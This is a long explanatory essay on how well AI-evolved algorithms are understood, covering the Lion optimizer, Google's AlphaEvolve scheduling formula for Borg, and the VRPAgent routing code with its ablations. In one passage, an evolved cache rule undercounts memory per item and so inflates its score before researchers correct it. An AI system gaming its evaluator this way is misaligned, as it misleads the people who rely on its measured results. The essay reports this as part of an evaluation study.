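Work from 2025 provides a simpler picture. The second formula can be rearranged as

new θ = (1 − ηλ) · θ + ηλ · (−sign(c)/λ).

The last bracket is always 1/λ or −1/λ. Across all the weights, these values give one corner of the box formed by the limits. The gradients determine which corner, and Lion moves the weights a small fraction of the way towards it. In the worked example, the new weight is 0.99 · 0.5 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.505, as before. A weighted average of two points in a box is also in the box, which explains the limit.

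Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a method of this kind in 1956. The Texas team listed it as a special case of their family of optimizers, and *Lions and Muons* (2025) later showed that Lion itself is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method for noisy gradients.

The theory also covers Muon, an optimizer that people designed in 2024, which updates each matrix of weights as a whole instead of one weight at a time. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) placed it in the same family as Lion. With weight decay, Muon limits how much each matrix can stretch its input, while Lion limits the size of each weight. Researchers could see this connection only after replacing the sign function with a general mathematical object, and nothing in Lion's code suggests doing so.

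### What is still a matter of testing

The theory explains some features of Lion much better than others:

| Part of Lion | What the theory explains | What people still choose by testing |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | why all weights have the same fixed limit | whether another function would work better |
| Weight decay λ | why the limit is 1/λ | the value of λ |
| β₁ and β₂ | why the rule converges when β₁ is smaller than β₂ | the values 0.9 and 0.99 |
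| Learning rate η | why smaller steps leave a smaller error | its value and how it changes during training |

The Texas team tested alternatives to the sign function. The sign worked best on an image model and a language model, both transformers (the design behind most current AI systems), but the trend reversed on an older type of image network. The team pointed out that the original search had used transformers. The search may therefore have selected the sign partly because of its evaluator, as with the thresholds in the packing rules.

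They also derived an ideal value for λ, which is 1 divided by the largest weight in the best unrestricted solution. Nobody knows that weight before training, so in practice people tune λ. In the Google team's experiments, λ ranged from 0.005 to 10, which puts the limit from 200 down to 0.1. Weights in language models are usually far below 1, so a limit of 200 has practically no effect and can't be the reason for any gains Lion made on those models.

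For β₁ and β₂, the Google team used 0.95 and 0.98 on language tasks instead of their own defaults. No derivation predicts either pair.

Proofs of how fast Lion converges haven't settled the matter. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) cites a guarantee that the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many steps. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) extends the guarantees to gradients with occasional extreme values. But it proves the same rate for Lion as for the simpler rule with β₁ = β₂, which did clearly worse in the Google team's tests.

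That guarantee also requires that weight decay, acting alone, would shrink a weight by no more than half over the whole training run. The Google team's largest language model meets this condition, but their ViT-B/16 run with λ = 10 doesn't, because weight decay alone would halve a weight about every 700 steps at the full learning rate.

### Lion and newer optimizers

The Google team had reported that Lion could train some language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned 11 optimizers separately for each of several model sizes. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly better, but it fell further behind as the models grew. Wen, Hall and colleagues also found that many published speedups came from poorly tuned baselines. In one common setup,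 adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone could double its speed.

Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. That gives a limit of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which is again well above most weights. Lion's learning rate and β₂ also had to change with the size of the model or the amount of data.

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found that Lion did poorly with small batches and much better with large ones. On a small model, it beat AdamW when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start of training. On a model with 720 million weights, it fell behind despite large batches, and AdEMAMix and MARS, two newer variants of AdamW, did best.

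A reader could have predicted from the second formula, without the later theory, that Lion would do worse with small batches. A gradient from a small batch is noisy, and because Lion uses only the sign, a weak and unreliable signal moves a weight as far as a strong one.

In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the fastest optimizers were Muon, SOAP and others that treat weights as matrices. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. The trend suggested that Muon would lose its lead at around 7 billion weights. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion weights, trained on trillions of words or word fragments.

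The theorems about Lion did not predict any of these rankings. They identify the problem that Lion solves, but a fast and a slow optimizer can solve the same problem. By the strict standard, Lion is only partly explained, because nobody has derived why it beat AdamW in the original tests or why it falls behind on larger language models. There was an early hint of the later results in the Google team's largest language experiment, where a model with 7.5 billion weights predicted text no better when trained with Lion than with the comparison optimizer.

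## Google's data-centre scheduling rule

Google tested an evolved scheduling rule and then deployed it across all its data centres, without a theory like the one for Lion. The rule is part of Borg, which assigns jobs to Google's machines. As Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues explain in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015), Borg places a job in two steps. It first finds the machines that meet the job's requirements and have enough room, then scores them and picks one. AlphaEvolve found a new formula for the second step.

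### Stranded resources

A job needs both processing power (CPUs) and memory. When a machine runs out of one, it can't accept more jobs, and whatever remains of the other is *stranded*.

Suppose two machines have 16 CPUs and 64 GB of memory each. Two light jobs need 8 CPUs and 8 GB each, and two heavy jobs need 8 CPUs and 56 GB each. One light and one heavy job fill a machine exactly, so all four jobs fit. But if Borg puts both light jobs on the first machine, they use all its CPUs and strand 48 GB of memory. A heavy job then goes on the second machine and leaves 8 CPUs and 8 GB free there. Together the machines have 8 CPUs and 56 GB free, exactly what the last job needs, but neither machine has both.

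Google's engineers had worked on this problem by hand for years. Borg's first scoring method, which they sometimes called "worst fit", spread jobs across all the machines. This left room for sudden increases in load but broke up the free space, so large jobs were hard to place. Filling machines as tightly as possible, known as "best fit", hurt jobs that needed more than their owners had requested. By 2015 Borg used a hybrid that aimed to reduce stranding, where one resource on a machine can't be used because another has run out. The hybrid packed jobs about 3% to 5% more efficiently than best fit.

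### The formula, term by term

Novikov and colleagues print the rule that AlphaEvolve evolved from the one then in production:

```
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
  cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
  mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem

  return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                 mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                 cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

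The variable names are misleading. "Residual" suggests what would be left over, but `cpu_residual` is the share of the machine's free CPUs that the job would take, and `mem_residual` is the same for memory. With c and m for these two shares, the score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Borg ranks the machine with the highest score first, so everything inside the brackets is a penalty. The first part, c + m, is small when the job would take little of the machine's free space, so it favours emptier machines.

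The other two terms are a ratio and its inverse. If x = c/m, they add up to x + 1/x, which can be rewritten as

x + 1/x = 2 + (x − 1)²/x.

A square is never negative, so for positive x the sum is smallest when x = 1, where it equals 2. It rises to 2.5 when either share is twice the other and to 4.25 when either is four times the other. This part of the formula penalises imbalance.

When c and m are equal, the machine's free CPUs and free memory are in the same ratio as the CPUs and memory the job needs, and they stay in that ratio after the job arrives. If every job matched its machine like this, each machine would run out of CPUs and memory at the same time, with neither left stranded.

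In the example with four jobs, the first light job has gone to machine 1 and the second light job has just arrived:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free CPUs and memory | 8 and 56 GB | 16 and 64 GB |
| c | 8/8 = 1 | 8/16 = 0.5 |
| m | 8/56 = 0.143 | 8/64 = 0.125 |
| c + m | 1.143 | 0.625 |
| m/c | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| c/m | 7 | 4 |
| Score | −8.29 | −4.88 |

The job goes to machine 2, which leaves each machine with exactly enough room for a heavy job. Both parts of the formula favour machine 2, but most of the difference comes from c/m. The job would take all of machine 1's free CPUs but only a seventh of its free memory.

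### What the formula leaves unexplained

The penalty for imbalance has a clear purpose. The preference for emptier machines is harder to justify, and it can lead to odd choices. Suppose a heavy job arrives when machine 1 has 8 CPUs and 56 GB free and machine 2 is empty. Machine 1 is a perfect fit, with c = m = 1, and scores −4. On machine 2 the job would take half the CPUs and seven eighths of the memory, which gives

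−(0.5 + 0.875 + 1.75 + 0.571) = −3.70.

So the formula ranks the empty machine higher. A later job that needs a whole machine would then have nowhere to run, which is the drawback Verma and colleagues described for worst fit.

This choice depends on the relative weights of the terms. All four terms have a weight of 1, which is also a choice, even though the formula seems to have no magic constants (the −1.0 only reverses the sign). If the two ratio terms counted double, the perfect fit would score −6 and the empty machine −6.02, and the job would go to machine 1. Neither the code nor the white paper gives a reason for equal weights.

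Borg may well avoid the odd choice in practice. According to Novikov and colleagues, it ranks machines by this score "among other objectives", some of which may favour tight packing. In 2015, Borg's objectives included spreading a job's parts across different power supplies and choosing machines that already had the necessary software. The function doesn't show how Borg combines these objectives or which resources it counts as free. In 2015, it counted resources as free if it could obtain them by evicting a less important job.

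A full explanation would also have to compare the formula with the rule it replaced, but the white paper doesn't print that rule. It also doesn't include an ablation of the four terms, such as dropping c + m to see whether the preference for emptier machines contributes anything. The paper's ablations removed parts of AlphaEvolve instead, using two mathematical tasks.

### How Google tested the rule

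During the search, a simulator scored each candidate on past snapshots of the jobs and machines in Google's data centres. The team then tested the best-scoring candidate on more recent data that the search had not used. It did better than the rule Google was using, and Google introduced it in all its data centres.

Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. When Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, they reported that the rule had been in production for more than a year. These production results are much better evidence than a benchmark score, because the rule kept working on jobs that nobody had seen when it evolved.

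The team had also considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which choices earn rewards. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reported that one such system, AlphaZero, had reduced the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19% in trials on Borg. This figure isn't comparable with 0.7%, because it is a maximum reduction in underused hardware, while 0.7% is an average share of all computing resources. If a tenth of the hardware were underused, cutting that by 19% would free 1.9% of the total.

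Novikov and colleagues say the evolved code outperformed a deep reinforcement learning approach, but give no figures. They also say it was clearly easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, and they call these qualities essential for such an important system.

### The case for doing without an explanation

The engineers who run Borg have good reasons not to wait for a theory of why the rule wins, which would not make the rule any safer to use. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so it can't send a job to a machine that lacks room, and the worst it can do is pack jobs badly. Borg records how much of each resource every job uses, so engineers can measure the packing. If it gets worse, they can edit a few lines or restore the old function.

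Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for computer systems in general in *Barbarians at the Gate*. Researchers can find out whether a new scheduler is faster by running it on representative workloads. They can also check fairly easily that a new program still does its job, for example by confirming that a load balancer has scheduled every task. Cheng and colleagues therefore consider systems research well suited to automated search.

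An explanation might also be out of date before anyone finished it. Nearly two years passed before anyone published a detailed explanation of the packing rule c14. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, argue that workloads and hardware change too quickly for people to keep redesigning rules by hand. They propose generating a new rule for each situation and replacing it when the situation changes. Their eight searches for rules that manage a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data) cost about $7 in language-model fees.

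People hold hand-written rules to the same standard, testing them on recorded workloads. *Vulcan* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, compared 17 caching algorithms on 106 recorded workloads and found that none was the best on even half of them. Borg's engineers compared scheduling policies by repacking recorded workloads in a simulator and counting the machines each policy needed.

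This is a strong argument for deploying the Borg rule, but a weaker one for the claim that readable code provides all four advantages DeepMind listed.

### What each advantage requires

Ease of deployment depends least on anyone understanding the rule. The rule is a short function with no neural network to train or run, and it would be just as easy to install with its variable names scrambled. Its safety comes mainly from its small role in Borg, which is only to rank suitable machines. A neural network limited to that role would have the same protection.

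The Vulcan experiments also show how much a narrow role helps. When a language model could write only the function that chose which of eight items to remove from a cache, none of its programs crashed or misused memory, but the best barely improved on the simple rules that had picked the eight items.

Readable code makes debugging easier when a line does something wrong. A reader can see that the Borg rule would divide by zero if a job requested no memory, unless another part of Borg prevents such requests. Tests can miss faults like this. When Dwivedula and colleagues had a coding agent write ten cache rules with few restrictions, one rule released the same piece of memory twice, and no test triggered the bug.

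In a separate evolutionary search, the best-scoring rule counted each item as 16 bytes of memory when it actually used up to 40. This let it store more than the cache should hold and inflated its score. The researchers corrected the fault by hand, but they consider manual review impractical for large numbers of generated programs. Vulcan therefore makes the model write in a restricted language, in which every valid program finishes and handles memory safely. Automated analysis can establish both properties without a human reading the code.

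Poor performance is harder to debug than a faulty line of code. If a data centre began to strand more memory, an engineer could calculate every score and still not know whether to reduce the weight of c + m or increase the weight of the ratio terms. The simulator would help the engineer find a change that scores well, but only by trial and error, which is how AlphaEvolve found the rule.

Knowing the cause of a failure can make such repairs easier. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) studies a Microsoft rule for routing network traffic. The rule sends small flows along their shortest paths first and then finds the best routes for the rest. It works badly when a few large flows share a bottleneck with many small ones, because the small flows take the capacity first. A specialised rule for this case serves the large flows first.

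The researchers also tested whether explanations help a language model repair the rule. For each failure, they compared the rule's decisions with the best possible ones and turned the differences into suggestions for the model. After one round of edits, the model produced better rules with these suggestions than with only the inputs on which the rule had failed. The study was small and covered one problem, and the suggestions explained why a rule failed, which can be easier than explaining why one succeeds. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that engineers can edit code well without an explanation.

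How predictable the rule is depends on what someone wants to predict. The code gives the exact score of any job on any machine, but so would a trained neural network. A short formula also lets people use algebra to prove things about every possible input. Algebra shows, for example, that no machine can score above −2, and that if two machines have the same ratio of free CPUs to free memory, the one with more of both always scores higher.

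Algebra on the formula can't predict how much Google will save. If Google bought machines with twice as much memory per CPU, the formula would tend to place jobs that need a lot of memory on them, but a reader couldn't tell whether more or less capacity would be stranded. Evolved rules can fail on new data, and even on familiar data a good average can hide failures. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) describes searches for rules that admit work to graphics processors. Optimising the average in those searches produced large average gains but severe losses on some workloads. The published 0.7% saving is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the rule made any data centre perform worse.

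Of the Borg rule's advantages, interpretability most needs qualifying. Readers can say what every line does and explain the penalty for imbalance, but they can't explain the equal weights or the preference for emptier machines, so they can't say why this formula beats the earlier one.

The best cache rule from *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead* also contains unexplained numbers, and far more of them. The program scores each stored item and removes the one with the lowest score. For example, it subtracts 15 points if an item has been used fewer than three times, and one point for every 300 units of time since the item's last use. Dwivedula and colleagues note that the code penalises old or large items and protects small or frequently used ones, but they give no reason for the amounts.

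Reading a program can sometimes reveal a likely reason for its success. In one case study by Cheng and colleagues, a program decides when to run a job on cheap cloud machines that the provider may take back at any moment. The best published rule uses every cheap machine it can get when the job is behind schedule, so it can waste time moving the job to machines that the provider soon takes back.

The evolved rule tracks how long cheap machines have recently lasted and waits when they seem unreliable and there is time to spare. It saved 7% more on average. The researchers could easily understand the code in all their case studies, and they attribute this partly to how little code was evolved. They leave open how to keep larger programs understandable. They also didn't remove the waiting step to measure its effect, so their explanation is only a plausible reading of the code.

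### A "counterintuitive" circuit

DeepMind has also praised a design for being hard to anticipate. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues quoted Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, on a circuit that AlphaEvolve had proposed for Google's AI chips. Dean said the design was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. Engineers may have worked out afterwards why the design is efficient, so it isn't necessarily unexplained.

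A circuit can be safe to adopt without an intuitive explanation because engineers can specify exactly what it must do. AlphaEvolve's earlier contribution to these chips removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and the chip designers confirmed that the result was correct. Novikov and colleagues stress that such a proposal must pass robust verification before Google uses it. If a check covers every possible input, no later input can make the circuit give a wrong answer. Engineers can also measure the circuit's size and power use directly.

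A scheduling rule has no such specification. Borg can guarantee that each job goes to a machine with enough room, but how much the rule saves depends on which jobs arrive next, so the engineers have to keep measuring the savings. The operators' argument therefore works best for the circuit, where a complete check can replace an explanation.

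## Vehicle-routing code that experts read and then took apart

Google published no test of the separate terms in its scheduling rule, but *VRPAgent* (Hottung, Berto and colleagues, 2025) includes such tests for a system that evolves code for planning delivery routes. A language model wrote parts of a route-planning program, and three expert co-authors reviewed and commented on the code. The revised paper of October 2026 also reports how much worse the routes became when the researchers removed the program's parts one at a time.

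The code handles three problems. In the basic one, vehicles start from a depot and visit every customer exactly once, no vehicle carries more than its capacity, and the total distance should be as short as possible. The second adds time windows for the visits. In the third, vehicles may skip customers, but each customer they visit earns a prize.

### Removing customers and putting them back

The program starts with a complete set of routes and tries to improve it, over and over. Each attempt has three steps:

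1. Remove a few customers from their routes.
2. Put the removed customers in some order.
3. Reinsert them one by one in that order, each at the cheapest place available.

Suppose customers A and B live in a town 10 km north of the depot, C and D live in a town 10 km south, and each van can serve two customers. One van serves A and C and the other serves B and D, so each drives 40 km. If the program removes only B, it can't shorten the total, because the first van is full and any other way of serving B adds 20 km. If it removes both B and C, then B can join A and C can join D, and the total falls from 80 km to 40 km.

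The order in step 2 matters because customers inserted earlier use up a van's capacity. If a van has 3 units left and the program first inserts a customer who needs 1, a customer who needs 3 no longer fits.

In a seminar talk, Greet Vanden Berghe traced this family of methods back to work by Paul Shaw in 1998. A leading hand-made version is SISRs, which Jan Christiaens and Vanden Berghe published in 2020 in *Slack Induction by String Removals for Vehicle Routing Problems*. According to *A decomposition-based approach for large-scale pickup and delivery problems* (2024), SISRs picks a customer at random and removes strings of consecutive visits from that customer's route and related ones. It then reinserts the customers at their best positions, occasionally skipping a position for variety. It removes strings to create slack, so that the affected vehicles have room for better insertions. The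 2020 paper calls the property behind the removal rule "spatial slack".

VRPAgent keeps step 3 fixed and has a language model write the code for steps 1 and 2. As with the Borg rule, the generated code has a narrow role, so bad code can make routes longer but can't make them break the problem's rules. During the search, the evaluator ran each candidate on 64 problems with 500 customers, for 20 seconds each. The score was the average cost of the routes plus a small penalty for the length of the code.

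The evolved code outperformed SISRs on all three problems. With 500 customers, its average cost on the basic problem was 36.60, against 36.65 for SISRs. The gains reached about 0.3% on larger versions of the other two problems, although the search that produced the code had never used more than 500 customers. The margins are small, but SISRs was already among the best methods available. Zhu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Refining Hybrid Genetic Search for CVRP via Reinforcement Learning-Finetuned LLM*, trained a compact language model to write a different component of a routing program, and its components also outperformed those designed by experts.

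### A bundle of rules chosen at random

The best program for the basic problem first draws the number of customers to remove, for example between 15 and 28. With a probability of 20% it begins by cutting a segment out of a random route, and otherwise it begins with a single random customer. It then repeatedly picks one of the customers already chosen and adds more in one of three ways:

- 60% of the time, it adds a customer who lives nearby.
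- 25% of the time, it adds a short segment of the same route.
- 15% of the time, it adds the customer just before or just after on the same route.

The program orders the removed customers by one of eight rules, which it picks at random. Some use a single property, such as a customer's demand or distance from the depot, and others combine several. The program also chooses at random whether to sort in ascending or descending order, and adds a little noise to the scores.

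The programs for the other two problems have the same structure but different numbers. The program for time windows, for example, removes 10 to 15 customers and has ten ordering rules.

One of the prompts in the search instructs the language model to propose new values for numbers such as these percentages, and to replace any magic numbers with constants defined at the start of each function. Naming a number this way doesn't explain why it has that value.

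Hand-written routing code also contains unexplained numbers. *Vehicle Routing Problem with Resource-Constrained Pickup and Delivery* (2026) uses fixed weights of 9, 3 and 5 to measure how closely related two customers are. People also design bundles of rules chosen at random, and Hottung and colleagues were not surprised to find one in the evolved code.

The search produced code without comments because Hottung and colleagues banned them in the prompts to save money and time. Apart from the length penalty, the search scored programs only on performance. Afterwards, the researchers had a language model add comments, divide the code into clearer functions and simplify its use of random numbers. They ran each new version on test problems and repeated the process until a version performed as well as the original. This check can catch a change that breaks the program but not a false comment like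 the one in the EoH packing rule.

### What the experts wrote

The three experts had 18, 15 and 8 years of experience in writing heuristics. Each reviewed all three programs on five criteria: readability, coherence, maintainability, interpretability and new ideas. The paper defines interpretability with the question "do we know why this code works well?", which is close to asking whether the code has been explained.

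Hottung and colleagues found the programs "relatively easy to interpret" and said the added comments and the division into functions made them easier to follow. The most experienced reviewer called the code for the basic problem surprisingly well written.

But the nine written comments, three per program, mostly answer the other four questions. All nine discuss the code's layout or how easy it is to follow, and mention which parts are familiar or new. Only one uses the word "interpretable", and none explains why the code beats SISRs. Hottung and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain how the code performs so well, and that the review "is not a scientific study" and doesn't support general conclusions.

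An earlier version of the paper, prepared for anonymous review, contained much harsher comments from three co-authors, presumably the same ones. The descriptions of the programs in the two versions match closely, so the experts seem to have read the same rules before the clean-up. They complained about deeply nested conditions, redundant code and needlessly complicated random choices, the kinds of fault the clean-up later addressed.

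They were also less sure why the code worked. Expert 1 wrote of the program for the prize problem that "if a student wrote this for me, I would demand a re-write", and found it exceptionally hard to say why it performed well. The expert called the time-window program "not very interpretable" and thought finding out what worked would take significant ablation. In the revised paper, however, Expert 1 says the time-window program can be considered interpretable.

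If the rules were the same, the clean-up made the code more readable but added no evidence about why it performs well. The experts may have known the ablation results by the second review, and those results would have been a good reason to change their minds, but none of the nine comments mentions them.

### What happened when parts were removed

For the ablations, Hottung and colleagues removed one part of a program at a time and ran the rest on 500 problems for 60 seconds each. They repeated this ten times and compared the average objective values with those of the full program. With ten pairs of runs, the smallest possible p-value in their statistical test is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, which occurs when all ten pairs differ in the same direction.

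The results for removing customers in the basic problem were:

| Part removed | Average cost | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.704 | | |
| Starting with a route segment | 36.706 | +0.005% | 0.375 |
| Adding the customer before or after | 36.707 | +0.009% | 0.064 |
| Adding a route segment | 36.718 | +0.04% | 0.002 |
| Adding a nearby customer | 37.720 | +2.8% | 0.002 |

A careful reader of the code could have predicted the result in the last row, because the other two ways of adding customers take them only from the same route. Without adding nearby customers, the program would remove customers from one route at a time, apart from a random fallback, and could rarely exchange customers between routes. The example with two vans shows why such exchanges matter.

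The ordering rules are much harder to judge from the code:

| Ordering rule removed | Average cost | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 36.704 | | |
| Nearest-neighbour chain | 36.701 | −0.008% | 0.037 |
| Demand | 36.701 | −0.007% | 0.131 |
| Demand and distance combined | 36.702 | −0.005% | 0.173 |
| Random order | 36.704 | 0.000% | 0.625 |
| Angle as seen from the depot | 36.705 | +0.003% | 0.432 |
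| Closeness to the other removed customers | 36.707 | +0.010% | 0.010 |
| Distance from their centre | 36.710 | +0.017% | 0.004 |
| Distance from the depot | 36.752 | +0.13% | 0.002 |

Hottung and colleagues say that most of the ordering rules had no significant effect, though for this problem that was true of only four of the eight. Three others helped, and distance from the depot mattered by far the most. Removing that rule alone erases roughly the program's whole lead over SISRs.

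The remaining rule, the nearest-neighbour chain, seems to do slight harm. It starts with a random customer and keeps moving to the closest one not yet in the list, which sounds sensible. The evidence of harm is weak, because eight independent tests of rules that did nothing would produce at least one p-value of 0.037 or lower about one time in four.

The pattern was stronger for the problem with time windows, where removing nine of the ten ordering rules made no significant difference. One of those nine was distance from the depot, the most important rule in the basic problem. Across the three problems, 15 of the 23 ordering rules had no significant effect, six helped and two were slightly harmful.

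To remove useless parts, the search used a prompt telling the language model to delete a component that might not matter, and a length penalty that favoured shorter programs. Useless rules may still have survived because the differences were too small to detect. In the ablations, the average cost typically varied by 0.002 to 0.003 from run to run. With 64 problems instead of 500, the variation would be nearly three times as large, and larger than the apparent effect of the nearest-neighbour chain. The search also lasted only 40 rounds, so it may never have tried some of the deletions.

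### How overlapping rules hide each other's contribution

An ordering rule may still be useful even if deleting it has no effect in these tests. The program still runs for the full 60 seconds, and the other rules take over the deleted rule's turns, so the test compares the rule with its replacements.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a program uses k rules equally often, rule i improves the routes by an average of vᵢ per use, and the average over all the rules is v̄. Deleting rule i changes the average improvement by

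(v̄ − vᵢ) / (k − 1).

If vᵢ equals v̄, the change is zero, however large v̄ is. With eight rules, deleting one that is twice as good as the average reduces the improvement by only a seventh.

The model is too simple to fit the measurements. It implies that the eight changes in cost should add up to zero, because deleting a better-than-average rule raises the cost and deleting a worse-than-average one lowers it. The measured changes add up to an increase of about 0.05, nearly all of it from deleting the rule about distance from the depot. That rule must do something the others can't replace. Each rule may also find most of the improvements it can even if the program uses it only one time in eight, in which case giving a deleted rule's turns to the others would gain little.

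Two rules can also find the same improvements, in which case deleting either one does no harm, but deleting both could do a lot. In the basic program, one rule sorts customers by their distance from the centre of the removed group and another by their closeness to its members, so the two often produce similar orders. Deleting them separately raised the cost by 0.006 and 0.004. Nobody has reported the effect of deleting both.

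Each of the eight ordering rules affects some of the program's attempts, so someone has to test combinations to find out whether one is redundant. The dead branches in the packing rule c12, by contrast, can never affect its choices, and a reader can identify them with certainty.

Such tests would be practical. Testing one version of the program takes 10 runs of 500 problems at 60 seconds each, or about 83 hours on a single processor core. Testing all 28 ways to delete two of the eight rules would take about a day and a half on 64 cores, the number Hottung and colleagues used for their searches. Testing all 255 combinations that keep at least one rule would take about two weeks on the same number of cores.

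Even a full set of these tests would show which rules matter but not why. Hottung and colleagues measured the importance of distance from the depot but did not explain it. They also removed whole rules without varying the probabilities, so the ablations don't show whether 60% is better than 50%.

### Could the experts have predicted the results?

Nobody asked the experts to identify which parts of the code were responsible for its performance, so the contrast between their review and the ablations doesn't show that they would have failed. It supports the narrower conclusion that experts can find code clear and sensible without identifying those parts.

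In the earlier version of the paper, two of the experts made predictions without being asked, and both seem to have been right. Expert 2 noticed that the basic program could cut out route segments both at the start and later on, and didn't think removing the initial step would matter. The ablation showed no significant effect. Expert 1 expected an ablation to show that some of the ordering rules were unnecessary. Reading the code helped the experts notice redundancy, although Expert 3 couldn't tell which of the many parameters mattered in practice.

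The revised comments are less useful for predicting which rules improve the routes. Expert 1 singled out two scoring rules as possibly new. The rule about closeness to the other removed customers turned out to help. The other, from the time-window program, combines five properties of each customer, and Expert 1 thought it looked well motivated. Removing this rule changed the average cost from 47.467 to 47.466, with a p-value of 1. But Expert 1 was judging whether the rules were new and sensible, not whether they improved the routes.

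A direct test would be to give the code to experts who had neither worked on the project nor seen the results. They would predict whether removing each part would raise the cost, lower it or make no detectable difference, and rank the parts by importance. Someone who answered "no difference" for every ordering rule would be right 15 times out of 23, so the scoring would have to reward identifying the rules that matter.

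A second group would see only a list of the rules. If both groups did equally well, the experts' success would come from knowing about routing rather than from reading the program. A third group would read the code from before the clean-up, to test whether the added comments and clearer structure improve predictions or only make the code more pleasant to read.

The experts could also try to predict where the code would stop beating SISRs. Hottung and colleagues already have one result to check such predictions against, from a heuristic they evolved separately for a standard set of 100 routing problems. It found better routes than SISRs on 71 of them and worse routes on 26, but had no significant advantage on problems with fewer than 250 customers.

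## What readers gain from clear models and added explanations

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could predict how a simpler model would behave, which nobody asked the routing experts to do with the evolved code. They had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices, most of them using a pricing formula. Some participants could see the numbers in the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Seeing the numbers made a short formula easier to predict but didn't help people notice when the formula was badly wrong.

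### When people can see the formula

The formula adds up fixed amounts, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version used only these two features and another used eight. The researchers ran four pre-registered experiments, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some got no formula, and the rest got either the short or the long version, with its numbers visible or as a black box. Everyone with a formula saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between these groups came from how the researchers presented the formula.

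After ten practice apartments, the participants worked through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high.

People who saw the numbers in the short formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people with the long black-box version followed theirs, even though the formula was more accurate than they were. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the numbers stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box did.

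A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the formula, and the harm disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned some of the 800 participants that its combination of rooms was unusual. Visible numbers still did harm among participants who got no warning, but made no significant difference among those who were warned.

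More detail could also make the formula's output harder to predict. In the first two experiments, people who saw all the numbers in the long version were the worst at guessing its output, even worse than people who saw no numbers. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same result both times.

The numbers in the formula distracted the participants, who were members of the public pricing apartments, not looking for faults in it. The researchers were looking for faults, and being able to read the numbers helped them. They noticed the large amount per bathroom and invented an apartment that would exploit it, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

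### Programmers and the code they accept

People who accept code from an AI system may not read it closely. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people who program with AI and found that only 25% read every line before running the code. The share was between 10% and 13% among those with up to seven years of experience, and about half among those with more.

Several experiments have measured how much people then understand. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial by Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior engineers solved two tasks with a programming library that was new to them. One group had an AI assistant, and the other had only documentation and web search. According to The Decoder, the group with the assistant scored around 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the other group scored around 65%. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of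 time on average.

How engineers used the assistant seems to have affected their scores. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn from the start.

The trial mainly measured whether people had learned the library, while *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understood their own programs. In that study, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

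The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about the resulting code. They had more trouble recognising which parts the code contained and saying what a given passage was for, but they did not do clearly worse on questions about how the website would change if someone altered a passage. The passage was on the screen, so a student who knew the programming language could work out the answer without remembering the program.

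Students who reviewed the agent's edits tended to understand the code better. Those who accepted edits file by file at least once answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 62% for those who at least once accepted edits by sending the next request. These groups were small, and the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming. Their average was still lower than that of the students who had written their own code.

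Among students who used the agent, those whose programs had a larger share of comments understood their code less well, although this doesn't show that the comments were the cause. One student said that comments showed where to add new features, but that "having not fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything".

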